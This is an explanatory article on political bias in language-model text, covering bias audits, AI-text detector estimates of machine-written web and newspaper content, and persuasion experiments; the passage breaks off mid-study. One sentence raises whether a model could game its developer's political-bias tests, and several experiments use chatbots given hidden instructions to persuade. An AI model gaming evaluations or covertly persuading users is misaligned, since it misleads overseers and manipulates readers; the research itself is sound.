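# Political bias in machine-written text and how to audit it

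## What machine-written text, political bias and auditing are

Machine-written text is published text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model has a political bias if it consistently favours one political side across many requests. An audit of that bias is a planned test of the model's outputs against a stated standard, reported in enough detail for others to repeat it. Auditors can also check which political side already published text favours.

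### How a model's text reaches the public

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, they give it an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it predicts that text well. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes the core task as producing the most likely continuation of a sequence. This stage produces a base model. Given the words "Rent control is", a base model might continue like a textbook, a campaign leaflet or an angry forum post, depending on what its training text makes likely. In the second stage, developers train the base model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its outputs, until it answers requests the way they want. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind the familiar chatbots. Either stage can introduce a political bias.

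At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore give a different text each time.

A language model may have written some of the training text, which is then called synthetic data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers who create such data on purpose to save human labour in the second stage, and others who train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers can also add synthetic data unknowingly, by collecting web pages that a model wrote.

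Some publishers and writers publish a model's draft whole. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 newspaper articles through a detection program and found one outlet, the *Argonaut*, where every article credited to an invented reporter was machine-written. Journalists more commonly use models for editing. In a survey that Russell and colleagues cite, over half used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. Models also summarise other people's reporting, and a summary can be politically slanted even when its sources are balanced. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested this by giving models equal shares of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. The smaller models of the Qwen2.5 family tended to produce left-leaning summaries, and the larger models of the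 Gemma 3 family tended to produce right-leaning ones.

### Slant, bias, error and propaganda

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to "write a short article on rent control" twenty times, each time in a new conversation. Rent control is a legal limit on rents, which in the United States the left tends to support and the right to oppose. One article reports that landlords under rent control sell their flats instead of letting them, quotes an economist and a builder, and leaves out the tenants who can stay in their homes because of the limit. Every sentence in the article may be true, but it takes a stance against rent control, and it has a political slant because it favours one political side.

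That one article is weak evidence about the model, since another might have taken the opposite side. If ten of the twenty articles oppose rent control and ten support it, the model has written twenty slanted texts but shows no preference between the sides. If seventeen oppose it, chance is a poor explanation, because a fair coin tossed twenty times splits seventeen to three or wider only about once in 400 runs. A split of twelve to eight or wider happens in about half of all runs.

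Even if seventeen out of twenty answers take the same stance, that shows only how the model answers that exact request. An issue bias is a tendency to take the same stance on one issue however the request is worded, so the auditor also has to ask for a blog post, a speech and a school essay. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. It took 1,000 request templates from real users' conversations, inserted 212 political issues into them, and collected five answers to each resulting request. It counted a clear tendency when at least half of a model's answers on an issue shared one stance.

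Political bias differs from issue bias in that it concerns many issues at once. A model that consistently opposes rent control and supports a carbon tax has two issue biases that fall on opposite sides of American party lines. Röttger and colleagues stress that to infer a political bias from issue biases, an auditor needs outside data on which parties or voters hold which positions. Researchers who study human authors also have to infer a tendency from single texts. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores the slant of each Reddit comment with weighted phrases from speeches in Congress, then averages six months of a person's comments to class that person as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning.

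A consistent stance is not always a fault. Of the 212 issues in IssueBench, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people would want a model to be even-handed about them. On other issues, whether a consistent stance is a fault depends on the standard the auditor chooses, and people disagree about what neutrality requires.

Factual error is a separate problem from bias. An article that gives the wrong year for a city's rent law doesn't favour anyone, and the one-sided article above contains no errors. Errors are common enough to need their own check. Russell and colleagues examined 200 newspaper articles by hand and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41% of those the detector had classed as machine-written and in 5% of those it had classed as human-written. Errors are evidence of bias when they consistently favour one side,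 for example if six of the twenty articles misquote a study and every misquotation makes rent control look worse.

Propaganda differs from bias in the intention of the people behind it. A model's outputs can therefore establish bias, but a charge of propaganda also needs evidence about those people. A landlords' association that orders twenty articles against rent control and posts them under invented names is running a propaganda campaign, even if the model that writes them has no bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on evidence from before December 2025, describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. A developer can also deliberately build a political preference into a model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of two political quizzes that its researchers gave to seven chatbots. Arya, which the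 social media company Gab designed to be conservative, scored at the far right of the scale on one quiz. But Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative platform Truth Social, came out on the liberal side in both. An auditor who inferred the owners' intentions from the answers would have been right about Arya and wrong about Truth Search.

### The concern as four claims

The worry about political bias in machine-written text is a chain of four claims, each of which researchers can test:

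1. Language models have political biases.
2. People publish these models' text in volume.
3. The text influences those who read it.
4. The text enters the training data or the search results of later models.

The evidence that models are biased is fairly good, though it dates quickly. Röttger and colleagues tested eight models that were current in November 2024. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, wrote mostly for or mostly against on 111 of the 212 issues without being told to take a side. On 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had voter data, the models' positions were closer to those of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight newer models the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, in 14 languages and many wordings. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average.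 The language, the phrasing of the instructions and the required form of the answer all shifted the results considerably, so a score from a single run partly reflects how the test was given. Each new release also needs a new test, because developers can change a model's leanings between versions.

The claim about volume has the most direct measurements. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages open to automated collection contained machine-written text in August 2026. But most of the growth came from sites that few others link to, including those of dog-walking services and roofing contractors, whose pages have no obvious politics. Assessing the concern requires the number of machine-written texts about contested issues, weighted by how many people read them, which a page count does not provide.

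It is harder to show that machine-written text influences readers than to show that there is a lot of it. Röttger and colleagues cite experiments in which model-written texts changed readers' attitudes on a range of issues. But a text written to persuade differs from a news summary that leaves out one side's best point, which is the kind of text an unintended bias would mostly produce. To test whether such text changes opinions, a researcher would have to randomly assign readers to slanted and balanced versions of the kind of text they ordinarily read, then ask for their opinions both immediately and some time later.

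Machine-written pages almost certainly get into the training text of later models, because, as Visokay and colleagues point out, the crawlable web is a main source of that text. Whether those models also pick up the pages' slant is an open question, since developers filter what they collect and then train the model further to follow instructions. Search is a faster route because it involves no training. A chatbot that looks up pages on rent control and summarises them can pass on their slant the same day.

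The case for auditing depends on each of these links. Even a marked bias does little public harm if hardly anyone publishes the text, or if the text is widely published but does not sway readers. A bias could outlive the model in which it began if later models learn it; otherwise the problem lasts only as long as the biased model stays in use and its text stays in circulation. Some audits have a narrower justification that does not depend on every link. Brookings describes a US executive order that limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A government that buys on those terms needs a way to check them, whatever the evidence on readers shows.

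### What an audit is and who can carry one out

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. Much of the work called auditing does not meet this definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI within larger systems and found that most had no external auditor and that they also fell short in adhering to a set standard, so they resembled ordinary evaluations. Research on political bias has a similar weakness. The Brookings researchers were independent of the companies they tested, but they knew of no shared industry benchmark for political bias, so they used quizzes that they themselves call imperfect.

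A developer has the best access to its own model and can audit it. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give such internal audits less credit, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. Brookings criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing too little about their political bias tests for anyone to judge whether a model could game them. External auditors include specialist firms, standards bodies, academic researchers, civil society groups and government agencies. Ordinary users can also take part, with some support. *WeAudit* (2025) reports on sessions in which users looked for bias in image generators. About half of those who answered a survey four months later had since tried to examine AI systems in their daily lives for bias or harm.

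An auditor from outside the company is not necessarily independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between industry and audit jobs, and for terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues is a mixed case. The research team includes staff of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector the whole study relies on, but the team also checked the detector against a competitor's on 1,000 articles, and the two agreed on 88.2% of them.

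Auditors also need access to the model, data and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats these as partly interchangeable, so an auditor who cannot see a model's internals might ask for more data instead. Ordinary paid access is enough for much of a political bias audit, because the audit tests the text the model produces. Auditors can seldom use it to explain why the model leans as it does.

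### Testing a model and testing published text

An auditor who tests a model controls the request. She can send it many times, change one word, and attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that word. She has to say exactly what she tested, because ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with filters and web access, and may answer differently from any one of those models alone. To score the answers, she often uses a judge model, a language model instructed to rate the slant or stance of each text. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, the judge compares each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing reference text and places it between them on a five-point scale.

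Such a test is limited because people may never publish those answers. They discard drafts, rewrite them or ask for a particular stance from the start. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that simulated requests with no history can miss harms that arise when a chatbot adapts to its user.

Published text is what readers actually see, but the auditor no longer knows what the writer asked for, which model answered or what an editor changed. Often she does not know whether a model was involved, so she relies on an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues of the Pew Research Center note in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) that detectors are better at estimating the share of machine-written text in a large collection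 than at judging single documents, which they sometimes misclassify. Detectors do not measure political slant, so the auditor has to measure it separately.

Suppose she collects twenty published articles on rent control that a detector marks as machine-written, and seventeen of them oppose it. The count is the same as in the chatbot experiment, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about the model. Landlords' associations may publish more than tenants' unions do, the writers may have asked for that stance, or an editor may have written the sharpest paragraphs. Russell and colleagues found that 42.7% of the newspaper articles in which they detected AI use mixed human and machine passages, and they say they cannot infer what part the model played in those. They also found machine-written words in a *Calexico Chronicle* article that the detector classed as human. The words were a quotation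 about school grounds, probably given to the reporter by someone who had used a chatbot to write it.

An audit of published text can show what readers were offered and which way it leaned politically. To trace the lean to a model, the auditor needs a comparison, such as human-written articles on the same issue from the same outlet, or the writer's drafts before and after the model edited them.

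## Measuring how much published text is machine-written

No one records which pages models wrote, so researchers estimate the share. They sample pages, work out when each one appeared, and run an AI-text detector on them. The more careful studies also correct the result for the detector's errors. Recent estimates for the web range from 10% to about half. Much of that spread comes from differences in sampling and dating, because the studies counted different kinds of pages.

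### What the web estimates count

The usual source of pages is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Its crawler can't get behind logins, so it misses much of social media and probably underrepresents paywalled sites. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a freely available version of the Pangram detector, which scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). They counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, which made up 10% of the July 2026 sample.

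A snapshot includes old pages that ChatGPT can't have written, because OpenAI only released it in November 2022. To look at newer pages alone, the Pew team needed publication dates, which only 10% to 15% of pages have in their code. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the machine-written share was 35%. This is consistent with the overall share of roughly 10% if about 29 of every 100 pages are that new. That is only a plausibility check, because dated pages are not a random sample. Blogs and news sites tend to date their pages, and a plumber's home page usually has no date.

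Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, instead sampled pages from the Internet Archive and used the date the Archive first saved each page as its publication date. Their 33 monthly samples run from August 2022 to May 2025. They kept only English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and scored that paragraph with Pangram v3, a commercial version of the detector. By mid-2025, Pangram classed about 35% of newly published websites as machine-written or machine-assisted. Old pages that the Archive had only just discovered would count as new, which would lower the figure.

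The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite. It covers 55,400 articles and "listicles" (articles in the form of a list) from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and estimated that 49.9% of new articles in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily machine-written. With Pangram and Copyleaks, an article counted only if most of its text was machine-written, which is a stricter threshold than Pew's. Graphite's share is still higher than Pew's, probably because companies use models to produce articles in bulk to attract search traffic. The sample excludes shop listings, contact pages and forum threads, which fill much of the web.

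| Study | What it counted | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 49.9% |
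| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 32.8% |

The trends also differ. Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported as a levelling-off. Visokay and colleagues, who count old and new pages together, find that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. A steady share among new articles can still raise the share among all pages as new pages join or replace older ones, but growth from this process alone would slow over time. The acceleration therefore probably comes from other material, such as business pages, or from old pages that their owners have rewritten with a model.

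### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags some human-written pages, and it misses some machine-written ones. Let *f* be the false-positive rate (the share of human-written pages it flags), *s* the detection rate (the share of machine-written pages it flags) and *p* the true machine-written share. The flagged share *q* is then made up of correct flags and false ones:

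q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

To find *f*, researchers run the detector on text older than ChatGPT. Graphite did this with 15,700 articles, and Pangram wrongly flagged 1.84% of them. To find *s*, Graphite had three current models write 2,000 articles each, and Pangram missed 1.4% on average, so *s* is 98.6%. If Pangram flags 50% of a collection, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.0184) / (0.986 − 0.0184), or 49.8%, so the correction makes little difference with a detector this accurate.

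Unedited drafts are the easiest machine-written text to detect, but published text has often been edited. Measured detection rates also depend on the choice of test texts. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected about 90% of fully machine-written English texts when the test included texts from the collection its developers had trained it on, and about 73% when it didn't. In other languages the rate was 36%, so each flagged page there represents nearly three machine-written ones.

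With about 1% of pages flagged before ChatGPT and a detection rate of 73%, the formula adjusts Pew's 10% to (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.73 − 0.01), or 12.5%. Visokay and colleagues estimate a much higher share, 32.8%, for English-only pages a month later, using the same archive and mainly the same detector. Detector error alone could explain the gap only if Open Pangram missed more than 70% of machine-written English pages.

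Two other differences probably account for much of the gap between the two results. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages that had under 500 characters of main text or no main text their software could read, which removed 42% of the pages the crawler had captured. They also seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in their study and about 1% in Pew's. Neither team has fully reconciled the two results. For now, the machine-written share of English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third, depending on how much text a page needs to be counted and how much machine editing makes it machine-written.

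The agreement between some of these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use a Pangram detector. Pew checked Open Pangram against the company's commercial model, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But Pangram's detectors tend to fail on the same texts. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version missed 36% of the machine-written texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those Open Pangram had caught. The best independent support comes from Graphite, which also used two detectors from rival companies and found a similar trend with them.

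### Newspapers and opinion pages

Newspapers matter more to an audit of political bias than the average web page does. Russell and colleagues collected 186,000 articles from the online editions of 1,528 American newspapers over three months in the summer of 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as machine-written and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine text, about 9% in all. The share was highest for weather reports (27.7%) and much lower for crime and justice (5.2%) and war (4.3%). It was 31% among articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish.

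At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, machine-written text was more common in opinion pieces, which carry more political argument, than in news articles. Pangram found it in 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of news articles from the same summer. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and machine writing. Guest writers, especially politicians, executives and scientists, used machine-written text the most, while the veteran columnists the researchers checked used almost none.

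Some of the flagged articles may be false positives. Pangram Labs reports a false-positive rate of about 0.001% on news text, but Graphite's figure for web articles is more than a thousand times higher. At Graphite's rate, errors alone would have produced more flags than Pangram raised in the three papers' news articles, so the true rate for such articles must be lower. Older articles provide a better test for opinion pieces. Pangram flagged 0.1% of the opinion pieces from the last months of 2022, most of which were published before ChatGPT's release. False positives can therefore explain very little of the 4.56%, unless opinion writers have since picked up a model's style without using one.

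Russell and colleagues read 100 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only five disclosed it.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a similar check for the news site Semafor on 310 guest columns that the same three newspapers published over a month in the summer of 2026. Pangram labelled 10 of them as machine-written and another 40 as partly machine-written, or 16% in total. Semafor left out staff columnists, who use AI least, so this figure is not comparable with the 4.56% from a year earlier.

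Semafor published the analysis during an argument over a *Wall Street Journal* article in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Pangram scored the text as 100% machine-written, and Druckenmiller confirmed that he now writes everything with AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, stood by the piece and said the important question is whether it reflects the author's original argument. Druckenmiller chose the article's position, so its slant is not evidence that the model is biased.

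In other cases it is less clear how much the writer contributed. Pangram also gave a score of 100% to a *Washington Post* column by the provost of Dartmouth College. He told Semafor that he wrote it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also said the *Post* edited it several times.

### When most flagged articles are human-written

The correction formula estimates the share of machine-written articles in a collection, but it doesn't identify which articles those are. When such articles are rare, a detector that is accurate overall can be wrong about most of the articles it flags.

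In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 articles (1%) are machine-written, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The detector flags 95 of the machine-written articles and 198 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Although it classifies 98% of all the articles correctly, 198 of its 293 flags (68%) are false. If half of the articles were machine-written, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only 2% of its flags would be false.

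The estimate of the total is still correct despite this problem. With 2.93% of articles flagged, the formula gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), which is 1%, the true share. But when the share is small, a slight error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. An auditor who believed the false-positive rate was 1.5% instead of 2% would estimate the machine-written share at about 1.5%, which is about 50% too high.

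False flags are the bigger danger for a political audit. An auditor who scored the slant of those 293 articles would mostly be measuring human writers. She can reduce the problem by counting only articles that two detectors of different design both flag. If their errors are independent and each has the rates above, about 4 human-written articles and 90 machine-written ones remain. Visokay and colleagues tested for independence between Open Pangram and Binoculars, a detector that relies on how predictable a text is to a language model. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, compared with the 5,422 expected by chance.

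Another safeguard is to compare writers' recent articles with their own earlier work, as Russell and colleagues did for ten reporters who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged 40% of the reporters' articles from 2025 but almost nothing they had written before ChatGPT, so their personal style is unlikely to have caused the flags.

### Do detectors favour one political side?

A detector's false-positive rate can also differ between left-wing and right-wing writers. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*. They used comments from 2019, when almost nobody could have used a model to write them, so any flag is an error. They took comments of more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Democratic and Republican Reddit forums, and others from the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News.

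The researchers conclude that detectors flag liberal discourse slightly more often than conservative discourse. On Reddit, a detector called RAIDAR flagged 17.9% of comments in the Democratic forum and 11.2% in the Republican one, while RADAR flagged 62% and 40%. Binoculars showed almost no difference, and Ghostbuster flagged more of the Republican comments (18%) than the Democratic ones (13%). On YouTube, the gaps between MSNBC and Fox were only two to four percentage points, mostly within the margins of error. CNN, which the researchers also count as liberal, had lower rates than Fox with two of the three standard detectors they ran on YouTube. The evidence for a general tilt against liberals is modest, though some detectors flagged the two Reddit forums at clearly different rates.

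Detectors seem to have less trouble with news articles. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on about 37,500 human-written articles that earlier researchers had labelled as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. No detector's error rate differed by more than two percentage points between left- and right-leaning articles. One of them, Desklib, wrongly flagged about 7% of the left-leaning articles, 5% of the right-leaning ones and 11% of the neutral ones.

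Both studies tested RADAR, which wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of the comments in the two Reddit forums but only about 1% of the news articles. It also caught only about 5% of the machine-written versions of those articles, so its low error rate on the originals is not evidence of skill. An error rate measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another, and most of the estimates above depend on Pangram, which neither study tested.

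Even a small difference in false-positive rates between left- and right-leaning articles can distort an audit. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 human-written and 50 machine-written articles on each political side. The detector catches 45 of the 50 on each side and has Desklib's false-positive rates, 7% for the left and 5% for the right. It flags 115 left-leaning articles and 95 right-leaning ones. An auditor who counted every flagged article as machine-written would report that 55% of machine-written articles lean left, when the true figure is 50%.

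The remedy is to measure the false-positive rate separately for each side, on articles from before ChatGPT, and to correct each side's estimate before comparing them. The same remedy applies to other groups of writers whose share may differ between the sides. Stowe (2026) found that detectors' biases on student essays were mostly inconsistent from one system to the next, but that essays by students still learning English were more likely to be classed as machine-written. A collection of articles on immigration could have this problem if immigrants wrote some of them.

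### Volume and readership

These counts leave out how many people read each page. The available measures of attention all suggest that widely read text is less often machine-written. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. Russell and colleagues found machine-written text in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. Links and old circulation figures only roughly indicate how many people read a text.

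Search results are closer to what people see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14% of the articles listed there as machine-written, along with 7% of those in first place and 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity cited. Graphite used a different detector for this study, with a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6%. The correction formula lowers the 14% to about 10%, the 7% to about 3% and the 18% to about 14%.

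Graphite concludes that machine-written articles do badly in search. But it is unfair to compare their share of search results with their share of new articles, which Graphite puts at about half, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. Those older pages have had longer to collect links, which could explain part of their better ranking. Graphite suspects that machine-written articles get less traffic than human-written ones, but it did not measure traffic.

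An outlet can use its own visitor statistics to calculate what share of its page views goes to machine-written articles. Outsiders have to substitute search positions, links or circulation for page views, and should say which they used.

### How machine-written text has changed the web

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how machine-written text affects the web. Most of the American adults they surveyed agreed with each belief. For each one, the researchers chose a measurable quantity and checked whether it rose or fell with the monthly share of machine-written text.

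The researchers found evidence for two of the six beliefs, that pages would become more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. In a direct comparison, machine-written pages also resembled one another 33% more than human-written pages did, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. The researchers found no significant evidence for the other four beliefs, which were that factual errors would increase, links to outside sources would become rarer, texts would grow longer while conveying less, and writing styles would converge. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a small effect.

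None of the six tests measured political bias. The first comes nearest, since it was worded in the survey as "the range of unique ideas and diverse viewpoints shrinks". But the researchers measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and those numbers depend heavily on topic. An article for rent control and an article against it could score as similar, while an article against rent control and one against a carbon tax could score as very different. To find out whether machine-written text has shifted the political balance of the web, someone would have to score the stance of the sampled pages on each issue and compare the machine-written pages with the rest.

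## Checking whether biased text changes what people think

Machine-written text could affect people's opinions when they write with an assistant that suggests words, talk with a chatbot, or read a finished text without knowing that a machine wrote it. The last case is the closest to reading articles on the web, but many of the largest experiments used chatbots.

The source of the bias also differs between experiments. In most, researchers instructed a model to take a side, which shows what a campaigner could achieve with it. In a few, they left the model as its developer made it and tested whether its ordinary leanings changed people's views. Only those few provide direct evidence about unintended bias. The main ones are two experiments with chatbots and one with finished texts.

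### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue one side. According to 500 independent judges, the posts these people wrote leaned toward the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

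Some of the same researchers later tested political issues, and Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, over 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had biased. When a participant typed "In my view", the model completed the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. Afterwards, everyone rated their position from 1 to 5. People who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored, about an eighth of the scale. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

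According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers attribute the effect to users writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. The suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which supports this explanation. But opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so writing the words can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because those people selected themselves. Since ready-made arguments had less effect, half a point is probably too high an estimate for a published article.

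Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that other experiments with autocomplete have had mixed results. All the shifts described above came from assistants that researchers had biased on purpose.

### Talking with a chatbot

Fisher and colleagues ran an experiment with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that was either neutral or had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

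The versions used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative one put more emphasis on safety and the liberal one put more on fairness. An auditor who looked only for false statements or loaded language could miss this kind of bias.

Two larger projects in 2025 also told their chatbots to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested British participants on policy issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covered the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Both found that short conversations changed opinions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the effect mostly to the number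 of factual claims the chatbots made, some of which were inaccurate.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reused the British design with a newer model and 1,500 UK adults. They kept the earlier team's most effective instructions, which told the model to argue with facts and to hide its goal. Support for the chatbot's side rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The average across all political issues would probably be lower, because the researchers had picked 60 issues on which people had already proved fairly easy to persuade.

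*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots shift voters' preferences without being told to persuade anyone. While Joe Biden was still running for re-election, 695 registered US voters each had a five-exchange conversation about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 wrote down their political thoughts without a chatbot. Before and after their conversations, the chatbot users each split 100% of their support between the two candidates. Compared with the people who only wrote, they moved 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points towards Biden, depending on the model.

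The paper's abstract gives a more striking figure, with Biden's lead rising from 0.7% to 4.6%. But the researchers counted anyone who moved off an exact 50–50 split as a voter for one side, so a tiny shift in preference could count as a whole vote.

It is also unclear whether the models' slant caused the shift. Undecided participants tended to move further towards Biden when their chatbot favoured him more strongly. Trump supporters showed no such pattern, and some complained about the chatbot's bias and became more attached to Trump. The researchers say they can't tell which aspect of the conversations moved people.

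Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared instructed and uninstructed chatbots directly. Their 1,523 American participants each considered a proposal on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a randomizer gave them one of these:

- a chatbot with instructions to argue the liberal or the conservative side
- a chatbot with no side to argue, chosen because its own answers on that topic were among the most liberal or the most conservative of the models tested
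- a chatbot with instructions to present both sides
- no conversation

After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported the proposal. The instructed chatbots moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards their side than the uninstructed ones, which had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points).

That estimate comes from comparing people who talked with the more liberal models and people who talked with the more conservative ones. Every model tested was on the Democratic side when it answered voter survey questions, so if both groups had moved left by the same amount, the comparison would not have shown it. The researchers also compared each group with participants who had a balanced conversation or none, and again found no difference, but those comparisons are less precise and could have missed a shared shift of a few points.

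The two results are therefore compatible. A short conversation with an uninstructed model might move opinions by a point or two, or not at all, but either way much less than a conversation with a model instructed to persuade.

### Reading a finished text

Finished texts can clearly change people's views when they are written to persuade. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, gave people either real propaganda articles or articles on the same claims by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Without an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a machine-written message supporting a policy, such as letting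 colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The team had chosen little-discussed issues so that participants would be open to persuasion.

Machine-written text doesn't seem to be much more persuasive than human-written text. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants, which found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes. If a model's article replaces a human-written one with the same slant, readers' opinions should end up about the same. A biased model's effect on public opinion therefore depends on how its articles differ from what people would otherwise have read.

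Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came close to testing that. Their 1,912 participants read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version. Others read one by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher but not to favour a side. Further groups read versions deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

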